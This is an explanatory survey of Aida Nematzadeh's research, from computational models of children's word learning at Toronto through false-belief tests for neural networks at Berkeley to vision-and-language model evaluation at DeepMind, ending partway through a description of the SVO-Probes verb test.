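# Aida Nematzadeh: from computational linguistics at Toronto to Google DeepMind

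## Toronto: computer models of how children learn words, 2011 to 2016

Aida Nematzadeh is a computer scientist who studies how people and machines learn the meaning of language. She earned her master's degree and doctorate in computer science at the University of Toronto, where she built computer models of how children learn words. She then did postdoctoral research with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where she is a senior staff research scientist. She works there on models that combine language with images and video, and much of her work there is on how to test them.

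The bibliography page *Aida Nematzadeh* dates her doctoral thesis, *Computational Modeling of Word Learning: The Role of Cognitive Processes*, to 2016. Suzanne Stevenson, a Toronto professor who models how children acquire language, co-wrote with Nematzadeh all the papers described below. Afsaneh Fazly was the first author of the word-learning model on which those papers build. Stevenson's publication list, *Suzanne Stevenson*, lists Fazly as a co-author of every paper with Nematzadeh from 2009 to 2014, on subjects including multiword verbs, late-talking children, memory and networks of related words. Fazly is on none of the papers from 2015 onward, when Nematzadeh and Stevenson began to work with Erin Grant, also at Toronto, on how widely a learner applies a new word.

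All of this work consists of cognitive models, which are computer programs meant to reproduce how people learn or think. Researchers judge these programs by whether they show the same patterns as people, including the same mistakes and delays, so a program that learned words faster than any child would be a poor model.

### The word-learning problem and the 2010 model

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the problem in 1960 with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, or running, or "look!", or something unconnected with the scene. Children face the same difficulty with nearly every word, and they usually hear the word inside a whole sentence. In *A Probabilistic Computational Model of Cross-Situational Word Learning*, Fazly, Alishahi and Stevenson (2010) distinguished three sources of difficulty: nothing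 marks which word goes with which part of the scene, the scene contains things that nobody is talking about, and sometimes the child doesn't perceive the thing a word refers to.

One proposed solution is cross-situational learning, in which a child works out a word's meaning by tracking what is present each time they hear it. A child who hears "ball" in the kitchen, the garden and the bath can rule out whatever changes between the three as the word's meaning. Some psychologists think children also need biases specific to word learning, such as an expectation that each thing has only one name, while others think general abilities and more experience are enough. Fazly and colleagues built their model to support the second view.

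The model receives a series of pairs, each consisting of an utterance, which is a set of words, and a scene, which is a set of semantic features (elements of meaning such as DRINK or ANIMAL). For every word *w*, the model stores a probability for every feature *f*, written p(f | w). Before a word first appears, all features are equally probable. The model processes the pairs one at a time and discards each pair afterward.

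The first step is alignment, in which the model divides each feature in the scene among the words of the utterance, according to what it has learned so far:

a(w | f) = p(f | w) / Σ p(f | w′)

The sum runs over all the words w′ in the utterance. In "she drinks milk", for example, if CONSUME already has a probability of 0.30 for "drinks" and 0.01 for each of the other two words (these numbers are invented), then "drinks" gets 0.30/0.32 of that feature, or about 94%. A feature that is equally improbable for all three words is split evenly. Features that belong to familiar words thus go mostly to those words, which leaves the other features for the unfamiliar ones. Fazly and colleagues also added a dummy word to each utterance to absorb features that the utterance didn't mention.

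In the second step the model adds the alignment to a running total for that word and feature:

assoc(w, f) = previous assoc(w, f) + a(w | f)

This total resembles a count of how often the two have occurred together, except that each occurrence counts only as much as the model's confidence that the word explains the feature. The third step turns the totals back into probabilities:

p(f | w) = [assoc(w, f) + λ] / [Σ assoc(w, f′) + β·λ]

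The sum runs over all the features seen so far, β is an upper limit on the expected number of features, and λ is a small number called the smoothing parameter. Because of λ, a feature that has never occurred with a word keeps a small probability, so one misleading scene cannot permanently rule out the right meaning. λ represents how open the learner is to meanings it has no evidence for, and several later studies change it.

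The model's utterances came from transcripts of adults talking with 12 British children aged between one year eight months and three years. No comparable record exists of what the children were looking at, so Fazly and colleagues generated each scene from a dictionary of correct meanings for the words in the utterance. They then made the scenes harder to learn from by adding irrelevant features and removing some relevant ones. The model has no access to the dictionary, but its scenes are already divided into distinct units of meaning. It also does not use grammar, which matters for learning some verbs. Buying and selling nearly always happen together, so a learner cannot tell the two words apart just by watching.

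### Late talkers, memory and networks of words

Late talkers are children whose vocabulary grows markedly more slowly than that of other children their age. The words they know are also less connected in meaning, and some of these children go on to have a lasting language impairment. In *A Computational Study of Late Talking in Word-Meaning Acquisition* (2011), Nematzadeh, Fazly and Stevenson examined whether slow development of attention could explain both the slow growth and the weaker connections. A large λ gives weight to features that are not in the scene, as with a learner who cannot yet concentrate on what is there, so they represented improving attention by making λ shrink over time. For the simulated late talker, λ fell much more slowly. It learned fewer words, and they were less connected in meaning.

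Children learn new words more easily once they have some general knowledge of categories, for example that foods share certain properties. In a second study, *Interaction of Word Learning and Semantic Category Formation in Late Talking*, Nematzadeh, Fazly and Stevenson (2012) had the model sort its nouns into clusters by learned meaning and use the clusters when aligning words with features. After 15,000 utterances, they compared the clusters with the noun categories of WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, using the F-score, which is high only when clusters are both pure and complete. Clusters made from the correct meanings scored 0.66, the typical learner's 0.51 and the late talker's 0.24. The late talker produced many tiny clusters and a few large, incoherent ones.

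When the model could draw on its clusters every thousand utterances, the typical learner improved and its advantage grew with time, but the late talker gained nothing. Slower attention would then impair both the learning of words and the formation of categories that should have made later words easier to learn. The simulation shows that slower attention alone could produce this pattern, but not that late-talking children have this deficit, because the researchers built it into the model. They also gave the model the WordNet category of each new noun, assuming that a child could infer it from context.

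Nematzadeh next studied the role of memory. People generally learn things better when repetitions are spread out than when they come one right after another, which psychologists call the spacing effect. A model that never forgets has trouble explaining this, because its totals grow with each repetition however long the gap. *A Computational Model of Memory, Attention, and Word Learning* (Nematzadeh, Fazly and Stevenson, 2012) proposed that forgetting and attention to novelty together produce the effect in word learning. With both mechanisms added, the model accounted for experimental results with children and for several patterns in adults.

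The last study of this group dealt with how words become organized. Psychologists often draw a person's vocabulary as a semantic network, in which lines join words of similar meaning. Earlier work had found that adult networks have a small-world structure, in which words form tightly connected clusters and short paths link almost any two words. They are also scale-free, meaning that a few words have many connections and most have few. A program could build such a network by comparing every word with every other word each time a meaning changes, but a child probably doesn't do that.

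Nematzadeh, Fazly and Stevenson (2014), in *A Cognitive Model of Semantic Network Learning*, looked for a method that needed less computation. Each time the model heard a noun, it compared that noun with only a small selection of others, making about 8% of the possible comparisons. The best selection method overall took half the words from clusters of similar meaning and half from the recent conversation. Over 50 runs on a vocabulary of 1,074 nouns, this method produced a small-world network 77% of the time, against 2% when the model picked words at random. Random selection did just as well, however, at producing networks whose distances matched WordNet's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.38, against 0.36). None of the networks was scale-free, so they only partly matched adult vocabularies.

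### Dalmatians, dogs and animals

Cross-situational learning cannot settle how widely a new word applies, however much evidence a child collects. Everything a child hears called "dog" is also an animal, so ANIMAL fits the word in every situation as well as DOG does. Deciding how widely to apply a word, for example to Dalmatians, all dogs or all animals, is called word generalization. Psychologists call the middle level, dog, the basic-level category, and several have argued that children start with a bias toward it.

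Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum had published experiments on this in 2007. They taught people an invented word such as "fep" from examples, using pictures for adults and toys for children. Some participants saw one example, say a Dalmatian. Others saw three Dalmatians, three different dogs, or three different animals. All then picked out the other feps from a set of animals, vehicles and vegetables. After one Dalmatian, adults tended to choose other dogs as well as other Dalmatians, but few other animals. After three Dalmatians, they chose far fewer other dogs, as if they thought three Dalmatians would be an unlikely set of examples for a word that meant any dog. After three different dogs, they extended the word to all dogs, and after three different animals, to all animals. Children behaved similarly, but with a weaker preference for the basic level (here, dogs).

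Xu and Tenenbaum also had a mathematical model that fitted these results, but it started with a complete hierarchy of categories and adults' similarity ratings, and it did not build up a word's meaning over time. In *A Computational Cognitive Model of Novel Word Generalization*, Nematzadeh, Grant and Stevenson (2015) set out to get the same behavior from the Toronto word learner, giving it less knowledge and no preference for any level of the hierarchy.

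They had to change the model first. In the 2010 version all the features of a word compete, so evidence for DALMATIAN counts against DOG, which makes no sense when every Dalmatian is a dog. The new version sorts features into groups, one for each level of the hierarchy. DALMATIAN competes with POODLE, and DOG competes with CAT, but DALMATIAN and DOG do not compete. Each group has its own version of the third formula:

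p(f | w) = [assoc(w, f) + γ] / [Σ assoc(w, f′) + k·γ]

The sum now covers only the features in the group, k is the number of features the model expects there, and γ is the group's smoothing parameter. The second change was to let γ grow with variety:

γ = γ₀ × (number of different types seen in the group)²

The distinction is between tokens and types. Three Dalmatians are three tokens of one type, while a Dalmatian, a poodle and a beagle are three tokens of three types. Linguists had long observed that people extend a pattern to new cases more readily when they have encountered it with many different types, and the formula incorporates this observation.

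The group of breeds shows the effect with k = 100 and γ₀ = 0.5, the values the researchers used for children. Each training utterance contains only the word "fep", so every alignment equals 1 and the association totals are simple counts.

- After one Dalmatian, γ is 0.5 and the denominator is 1 + 50 = 51. A breed not yet seen has probability 0.5/51, and DALMATIAN has 1.5/51, which is 3 times as much.
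- After three Dalmatians, the denominator is 53. An unseen breed has 0.5/53 and DALMATIAN has 3.5/53, 7 times as much.
- After three different breeds, γ is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and the denominator is 3 + 450 = 453. An unseen breed has 4.5/453, and each of the three seen breeds has 5.5/453, only 1.22 times as much.

The probability of an unseen breed stays just under 1% throughout, but the gap between it and the probability of the seen breeds changes. The gap is larger, and the word's meaning narrower, when the examples repeat than when they vary.

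To score an object, Nematzadeh and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of its four features: its breed or equivalent, its basic-level kind, its broad category, and a feature unique to that object. They then subtracted the object's probability before training, averaged the results over test objects of the same sort, and expressed the averages as shares adding up to 1. With the child settings, this calculation gives the following shares.

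| Training examples | Same narrow kind (another Dalmatian) | Same basic-level kind (another dog) | Same broad category only (another animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Three breeds of dog | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Three kinds of animal | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The model's results match the pattern Xu and Tenenbaum found in children. After seeing a new word paired with one Dalmatian, the learner sometimes extends the word to other dogs but rarely to other animals. After three Dalmatians, it mostly limits the word to Dalmatians, and after varied examples, it extends the word to the category they share. Nematzadeh and colleagues concluded that a learner can prefer basic-level categories without a built-in preference, because the counts of types and tokens produce one.

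The one-example result is hardly a preference for the basic level, though. With equal settings at every level, each level that a test object shares with the Dalmatian multiplies its probability by 3. Other dogs share one more level than other animals do and one fewer than other Dalmatians, so the probability falls evenly from Dalmatians to dogs to other animals, with the basic level in the middle. The contrast between one Dalmatian and three is more telling, since the learner's input contains exactly the same features in both cases and only the counts differ.

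The model's results can also be compared with people's only in their overall pattern, because Xu and Tenenbaum reported the percentage of test objects that participants chose, whereas the model yields relative shares. For adults, whose bias toward the basic level is stronger than children's, the researchers set γ₀ higher for narrower categories, from 0.2 for broad categories up to 1.0 for breeds. They reasoned that adults have learned to expect new breeds of dog more than wholly new kinds of animal. But they found the particular values by searching for ones that reproduced the adult results, so the adult fit is weaker evidence than the child fit.

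A further test used data from Joshua Abbott, Joseph Austerweil and Tom Griffiths, who had repeated the experiment with adults in 2012 using other categories. People extended a new word to the basic level readily for seats, moderately for clothing and not at all for containers. Xu and Tenenbaum's model did not reproduce these differences when the training examples were three objects of the same narrow kind. Nematzadeh and colleagues noticed that the containers were varied, including a cigar box, a trash can and a mailbox, while the seats were all kinds of chair. They assumed that people notice more distinguishing features when the objects are more varied, and gave the model 4 feature groups for seats, 8 for clothing and 12 for containers. The model then reproduced the order found in people. The assumption is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the stimuli and the human results, and nobody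 had measured how many features people use.

Nematzadeh and colleagues acknowledged the remaining shortcoming. The model has no information that Dalmatians are dogs, but each feature it receives is already assigned to a level, so the input distinguishes DOG as more specific than ANIMAL from the start, which a child has to learn. They left later work to show that a learner could learn the levels from the input.

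Other researchers had found that changing when people see the examples could reverse the usual pattern of basic-level generalization. A model working from counts alone cannot explain this, because timing does not change the counts. In *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (2016), Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson combined the generalization model with forgetting and attention to novelty, the two mechanisms from the earlier work on spacing. The combined model, which was still sensitive to types and tokens, reproduced the human results under the different timings.

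## Berkeley: word learning, word meaning and false-belief tests for neural networks

Griffiths was a professor of psychology at Berkeley, and his curriculum vitae lists Nematzadeh among his former postdoctoral researchers. She is affiliated with Berkeley on papers from 2017 and with DeepMind on a conference paper from autumn 2018. In these years she continued the word-learning research with Stevenson, compared computer representations of words with people's associations, and began to test whether neural networks could answer questions about what people believe.

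### How words compete for meanings

In the 2010 Toronto model, the words of an utterance compete for each feature of the scene. Nematzadeh, Beekhuizen and colleagues (2017), in *Calculating Probabilities Simplifies Word Learning*, examined whether other kinds of competition would work better. They wanted to show that mutual exclusivity, a bias toward one word per meaning and one meaning per word, could arise from competition within the learning mechanism. For example, a child who sees a ball and an unfamiliar object, and hears the invented word "dax", tends to choose the unfamiliar object.

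They first grouped the features of each scene into referents, a referent being whatever a single word refers to. They then compared three rules for deciding how strongly to link a word with a referent:

- With no competition, the strength depends only on how similar the referent is to the meaning the model has learned for the word so far.
- With referent competition, the model divides each word among the referents in the scene.
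- With word competition, the model divides each referent among the words in the utterance.

Suppose the model has learned "ball" but not "dax", and receives both words with a scene containing a ball and a strange object. In this invented example, "ball" has a similarity of 0.9 to the ball and 0.01 to the strange object, while "dax" has 0.1 to each. Under referent competition, "dax" splits evenly between the two objects, so the model learns nothing about which is right. Under word competition, "dax" gets 0.1/0.11 of the strange object, or 91%, but only 0.1/1.0 of the ball, or 10%. Word competition therefore uses what the model has already learned about other words, which referent competition ignores.

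After 20,000 utterances, the researchers scored how closely the learned meanings matched the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Word competition averaged 0.96, the 2010 model 0.86, and the other two rules 0.83 each. The two rules without word competition did far worse on words seen fewer than five times than on common words, while the 2010 model and the new word-competition rule each did as well on rare words as on common ones. The new rule was the only one that still did well on utterances of five words or more. No rule helped much when the scenes contained many things nobody was talking about. The researchers suggested that attention may have to narrow down the scene before this kind of learning begins.

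Before joining DeepMind, Nematzadeh worked with Zahra Shekarchi of Toronto, Griffiths and Stevenson to extend the comparison. In *Competition in Cross-situational Word Learning* (2020), they distinguished three points at which competition can enter: when the learner links words to referents in a single scene, stores a word's meaning, and later uses the word. They built six models by combining the three linking rules with two ways of storing a meaning. One way keeps the raw running totals. The other, which the 2010 model combines with word competition, turns the totals into probabilities, so when one referent's probability rises, the others fall.

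The third kind of competition was the same for all six models, because it came from the scoring. The researchers measured comprehension by the cosine similarity between a word's learned meaning and its correct meaning. This similarity falls when the word also has strong links to wrong referents.

Over 6,000 utterances, the two models with word competition did best, and about equally well. When the researchers added referents from neighboring utterances to each scene, the score of the model with raw totals fell by 12% and that of the 2010 model by 21%. On words that occurred fewer than five times, the two scored 0.93 and 0.89, at least 0.24 above the other four models. The best combination was therefore word competition while learning from a scene, and referent competition only when using the word.

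This combination also made it possible to learn homonyms such as "bat". The researchers trained the two best models on 1,000 utterances, then gave them ten more in which a familiar word had a new meaning. The model with raw totals learned the second meaning and kept the first. In the 2010 model, the first meaning lost probability as the second gained it. Children eventually learn homonyms, which counts in favor of the newer model. But the study mostly measured how well each model learned the correct meanings and did not fit the models to children's responses, so it is better evidence of which model learns most effectively than of which most resembles a child.

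### Word vectors and human associations

Many language programs represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Word2Vec and GloVe were two popular methods of the 2010s. *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) compared them with data from an experiment in which about 6,000 people read cue words and wrote down the first word that came to mind. The data cover 5,018 cues.

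Human word associations have two properties that are hard to represent with vectors. First, they are often lopsided. In more than 85% of the pairs, one word brought the other to mind at least ten times as often as the reverse, but the usual measure of similarity between vectors, the cosine of the angle between them, is the same in both directions. Second, human associations don't carry over from one pair to the next. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". If the vectors in each of the first two pairs are very close together, those for "asteroid" and "buckle" must be fairly close as well. Nematzadeh and her co-authors converted the vectors into probabilities, which can differ by direction. This captured some of the lopsidedness but did not solve the second problem.

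As a baseline, they counted how often words appeared near each other and turned the counts into proportions. On 8 million words of school reading material, these proportions had a correlation of 0.21 with human associations, compared with 0.25 for the better version of Word2Vec and 0.20 for GloVe. The baseline also reproduced the "asteroid" and "buckle" pattern, since proportions don't have to follow the geometric rules that distances do.

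The comparison also favored counting because most of its words were common and so had plenty of occurrences to count. The researchers left open whether vectors would do better on rare words. None of the methods predicted human associations closely. The best correlation was 0.27, from GloVe vectors trained on about 6 billion words.

### The first false-belief tests for neural networks

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often study it with a false-belief task, which tests whether someone can say what another person believes when that belief is wrong. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test of 1985, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Most three-year-olds say Sally will look for the marble in the box, where it is, while most older children say the basket.

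In the mid-2010s, researchers were building memory-augmented neural networks, which store the sentences of a story in a separate memory and look them up to answer questions. These networks did well on bAbi, a Facebook collection of 20 simple question-answering tasks, none of which involved beliefs. For *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (2017), Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths wrote bAbi-style stories that involved beliefs.

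They tested the end-to-end memory network, which turns each sentence *i* into a vector m_i and the question into a vector u. It then gives each sentence a weight:

p_i = exp(u · m_i) / Σ exp(u · m_j)

The sum runs over all the stored sentences, so the weights add up to 1, and the sentences that best match the question get most of the weight. The network uses these weights to average a second set of sentence vectors, adds the question vector, and produces an answer from the result.

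The researchers trained the network on several kinds of stories. After training only on stories that stated Sally's belief outright, the network passed the false-belief test but failed when Sally had watched the milk being moved. It had apparently learned to find the sentence that mentioned both Sally and a container. Even when the training stories had the same form as the test stories, its median accuracy was only about 55%.

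Grant and her co-authors then gave the network a separate memory for each character, containing only the sentences that character had witnessed, and another containing every sentence. The network had to learn which memory to use, and it became nearly perfect when trained on the most varied stories. However, the researchers had supplied the information about who witnessed what, and working that out is a large part of the task.

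### Memory, reality and belief

Kaylee Burns and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, both at Berkeley, joined the larger study that followed. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) noted that one correct answer proves little. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket may simply have missed that the marble was moved. Psychologists therefore also ask where the marble was at the beginning and where it really is, and the new tests included the same questions.

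In a typical story, Anne and Sally are in the kitchen and the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In a second type of story, Sally never leaves. In a third, she returns after Anne has gone and sees the milk in the pantry, because all containers in these stories are transparent. Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it. The correct answers are as follows.

| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves | Sally leaves and returns after Anne has gone |
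|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order belief: where will Sally look? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order belief: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The study tested the memory network, the 2017 version with separate memories, and two other designs. The recurrent entity network keeps a record of the people and objects in a story and updates it with every sentence. The relation network processes every pair of sentences together with the question. The researchers trained all four models in the same way, on 10,000 examples, and counted a model as successful only if its accuracy exceeded 95% across the whole set of tasks.

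Each test contained one story in the easy version, and four in a row followed by a single question in the harder one. The researchers also repeated both versions with irrelevant sentences inserted at random places. The training data had contained no such sentences.

| Model | One story | One story, with added sentences | Four stories | Four stories, with added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 90.3% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
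| Separate memories | 100% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Recurrent entity network | 100% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| Relation network | 100% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

No model reached 95% on the harder version. The relation network scored highest on it, but lost more than 17 points when the irrelevant sentences appeared. Nematzadeh and colleagues concluded that none of the models used the meaning of the sentences in their reasoning.

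The models failed in different ways, however. When asked where Sally would look if she had a false belief, the memory network was right 17% of the time and the version with separate memories 56%. The recurrent entity network fell short of 95% only on the memory question, about where the milk had been earlier, on which it scored about 75%. The researchers considered these failures related, because both questions require a model to represent a situation that differs from the present one. When they cut the memory network's capacity from 50 sentences to 10, so that it held at most two full stories, its score on the false-belief question rose to 97.5%.

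The memory network also did worse on first-order questions than on second-order ones, the opposite of people. In *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) looked for the reason in the weights the network gave to each sentence. The second-order answer is "fridge" in both types of story in which Sally leaves, so a model can get it right by checking whether anyone exited. The first-order answer differs between those two types, which are otherwise very similar. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the first-order question the same answer in both types, which made some of the answers incorrect. The network learned to give that answer every time, so it was sorting stories into types without working out what Sally believed.

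### The 2019 criticism and a new test

Three researchers at Facebook showed that sorting was enough to solve the whole test. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, wrote a short set of rules that scored 100% on both the easy and the harder versions while ignoring who the characters were:

- If the question contains "beginning", give the object's first location.
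- If it contains "really", give the last location.
- If it contains "look", give the location just before the last exit.
- If it contains "think", give the location just before the first exit.

If nobody leaves after the object appears, the last two rules give the object's last location. In the story where Sally leaves and later returns, Anne is the last to leave, when the milk is already in the pantry, so the third rule correctly gives "pantry". Sally is the first to leave, while the milk is still in the fridge, so the fourth rule correctly gives "fridge". The rules work because each type of story follows a fixed template.

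Le and his co-authors built a replacement, ToMi, which uses one random generator for all types of story. The generator varies the order of events, adds unrelated characters and statements, and changes whose belief the question is about. They asked six questions about every story and counted a story as correct only if the model answered all six correctly. Otherwise a model could do well on belief questions by doing worse on questions about reality.

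The simple rules answered all six questions correctly for only 36.5% of the new stories. The memory network did so for 44.3%, the relation network for 57.4% and the recurrent entity network for 66.8%. On first-order questions about false beliefs, the three networks scored 13%, 10% and 55%.

The criticism therefore weakens any claim that a model with a high score on the 2018 test has a theory of mind, but it supports the finding that these networks lacked one. Nematzadeh and colleagues had already called their data a diagnostic tool and warned that success on such toy tasks would not be sufficient evidence of reasoning. Le and colleagues got higher scores from the same networks on the 2018 data than the 2018 paper had reported, including 90.7% for the memory network on the harder version. They could not establish why, but thought that more extensive tuning might explain it.

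### From answering questions to choosing actions

Large language models soon outperformed these networks. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) used ToMi as its starting point. Nematzadeh was one of its twelve authors, most of whom worked or interned at Google. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered 93% of the ToMi questions correctly, and then examined whether models could use such answers to decide what to do.

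Thinking for Doing is a task adapted from about 500 ToMi stories. In one story, Owen leaves a suit in a cupboard, and Nathan moves it to a basket while Owen is away. The new version adds that both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model has to choose which of them to help by telling him where it is. The answer is Owen, but the question doesn't mention beliefs. People found this easy, with at least 17 of 20 participants agreeing on each of about 80 examples.

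| Model | ToMi questions | Choosing whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, smaller version | 87% | 16% |
| PaLM 2, larger version | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 26% |

To find the cause, the researchers gave the models hints. Scores rose sharply when they told the models that the useful information concerned an object's location, or told them where Owen would look. Spelling out background assumptions, such as that both containers were in the same room, made little difference. The models could therefore choose the right action once they had the relevant inference, but often failed to identify which inference mattered.

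The researchers then wrote a prompt called Foresee and Reflect, which instructs a model to predict what each character will face next and then consider which action would help. It raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%, more than standard step-by-step reasoning prompts did. But the prompt supplies part of the missing skill, because it directs the model to people's future difficulties, which determine the answer in these stories.

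Later models do well on classic false-belief tests, unlike the models of 2018. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. It also describes Tomer Ullman's objection, which resembles the one from 2019. In a familiar story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the label had misled them. Models may have been trained on so many versions of these stories that they can answer correctly from familiarity.

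For this reason, a Google team replaced the stories with a game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model were given different professions and the same four words, and had to choose the same word without communicating. One word suited the first profession, another suited the second, a third loosely suited both, and the fourth was a common word unrelated to either. If only the first player knows both professions, that player should choose the word that suits the second, who cannot know what would suit the first. To succeed, a player must keep track of who knows what, as in the Sally-Anne test, but has no familiar story to imitate.

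Of the 14 models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected in nearly every game of this kind, while most of the others did so in about 20% to 30%. When neither player knew the other's profession, the best choice was the unrelated word. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty with this unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. The other models were mostly small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated the professions and words for the game, which may have given it an advantage.

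## DeepMind: what models learn from images, video and text, 2018 to 2023

Nematzadeh and colleagues presented their theory-of-mind tests at a conference in Brussels that opened on October 31, 2018. Their paper listed her affiliation as DeepMind. Griffiths had by then moved to Princeton.

The Toronto models learned from artificial scenes, while the neural networks Nematzadeh worked on at DeepMind learn from real photographs, video and text. The scores below are for models from before 2024, which are much weaker than those of 2026.

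### Learning language from video

Two papers from 2020 used instructional videos from YouTube, in which people explain a task while doing it. Sigurdsson, Alayrac and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Grounding in Video for Unsupervised Word Translation*, used them to translate words without a dictionary or any translated text. They took the idea from bilingual children, who hear a sentence and its translation at different times. A child may hear "the dog is eating" on Monday and "le chien mange" on Friday, and see a similar scene both times.

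The system has one network that turns a video clip *z* into a vector h(z), and another for each language that turns a piece of narration *x* into a vector f(x). Training raises the following fraction for each clip and its own narration:

exp(f(x) · h(z)) / [exp(f(x) · h(z)) + Σ exp(f(x′) · h(z′))]

The sum is over mismatched pairs of clips and narrations, so the fraction is close to 1 when a clip fits its own narration much better than the clips and narrations in those pairs fit each other. The English and French videos are different, but the same video network processes both, so English and French words that accompany similar pictures get similar vectors. The system translates a word by choosing the word with the nearest vector in the other language.

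The system correctly translated 28.0% of about 1,000 common English words into French, and 45.3% of those that describe something visible. A simpler method, which paired similar-looking English and French clips and counted which words occurred together, scored 12.5% and 18.6%.

Sigurdsson and colleagues then used the result as the starting point for an existing method that aligns two languages by comparing how words are distributed in text. On a harder list of 1,500 words, the combined method translated 28.9% into French, 17.7% into Korean and 15.1% into Japanese, compared with 28.4%, 13.0% and 13.7% for the best text-only method. Video helped most when the texts in the two languages were of different kinds. When the English text came from Wikipedia and the French text from video narration, the combined method's top ten choices included a correct translation for 32.6% of words, compared with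 less than 0.5% for the text-only methods. When both texts came from Wikipedia, the text-only methods did slightly better than the combined method. A method that started from 5,000 translated word pairs did much better than video, reaching 57.9% for French.

In *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration* (2020), Fried, Alayrac and colleagues used similar videos to find where each action begins and ends. Their collection had 2,700 videos of 18 tasks, such as making pancakes. During training, the model had no labels showing when each step happened. It relied on two weaker signals, the usual order of the steps and the narration, which often mentions a step before or after it happens.

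The model treats a video as a series of regions, each either a step or background, such as the presenter thanking viewers. It learns what each step looks like and how long the step tends to last. Since 72% of the footage is background, the researchers reported accuracy on the steps separately. They also measured how many kinds of step a method could locate when it had to pick a single moment for each.

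| Method | All footage labeled correctly | Step footage labeled correctly | Steps located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything as background | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Space the steps evenly in their usual order | 55.6% | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| Model with step order | 55.5% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Model with narration | 65.7% | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| Model with both | 61.2% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Earlier method with both | 71.0% | 1.8% | 24.5% |
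| Model trained on correct labels | 60.5% | 49.4% | 28.7% |

Step order and narration together nearly doubled the model's accuracy on steps compared with order alone. With order alone, the model did no better overall than spacing the steps evenly without looking at the video. The earlier method looked strong on the first measure because it labeled 97% of the footage as background.

### How a vision-and-language model is trained

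A vision-and-language model is one trained on images or video together with text. By 2021 many of these models were transformers, neural networks that represent each word or image region as a vector and repeatedly update it with information from the others. This update is called attention. Each vector supplies a query *q*, and the vectors it can draw on supply keys *K* and values *V*:

softmax(q · K / √d) V

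Here *d* is the length of a key. Softmax turns the matches between the query and the keys into weights, using the same formula that the memory network applied to sentences. If the query comes from the word "dog" and the keys come from the image, the region that shows the dog can get most of the weight.

Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, varied the ingredients of such a model one at a time. Their standard model learned from 2.7 million web images and captions through three training objectives:

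- **Hidden words:** predict a missing word of the caption from the image and the remaining words.
- **Hidden regions:** predict what kind of object is in a missing part of the image.
- **Matching:** decide whether a caption belongs to an image or comes from another one.

In the main test, the model had to match a caption to its photograph out of 1,000, all from a collection it had not trained on. The score is how often it ranked the right photograph first.

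| Version of the model | Right photograph first |
|---|---|
| Standard, with words drawing on the image and the image on words | 41.9% |
| Only one layer of this two-way attention | 37.2% |
| Best version with attention in one direction | 33.6% |
| No attention between words and image | 16.9% |
| Standard, without the hidden-region objective | 41.1% |
| Standard, without the hidden-word objective | 20.2% |

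Models with a single layer of two-way attention did better than deeper models without it. The hidden-region objective made almost no difference once the researchers had adjusted the training settings. A stricter matching objective, which compares the right caption with many wrong ones at once, helped models without two-way attention but not those with it.

Models usually did better when trained on larger datasets, but those trained on 1 million captioned photographs from Flickr did worse than those trained on MSCOCO, which has only 83,000 images. Paid annotators wrote the MSCOCO captions to describe the pictures, while Flickr users often write about something else. Wording also mattered, since models did worse when they trained on the same MSCOCO images with transcripts of spoken descriptions instead of the written captions. The language of the transcripts was less like that of the test captions.

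### Testing verbs

A model can often find the right photograph by recognizing the objects in it, without recognizing the action. In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) therefore built SVO-Probes, a test set designed to isolate a model's understanding of verbs. Named for subject, verb and object, it has more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs and covers 421 verbs.

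One item starts from the combination *girl, lie, grass*. The model has to accept a sentence such as "A girl is lying on the grass" for a matching photograph and reject it for one that differs in a single respect:

- **Subject:** a puppy lying on grass
- **Verb:** a girl sitting on grass
- **Object:** a girl lying on a beach

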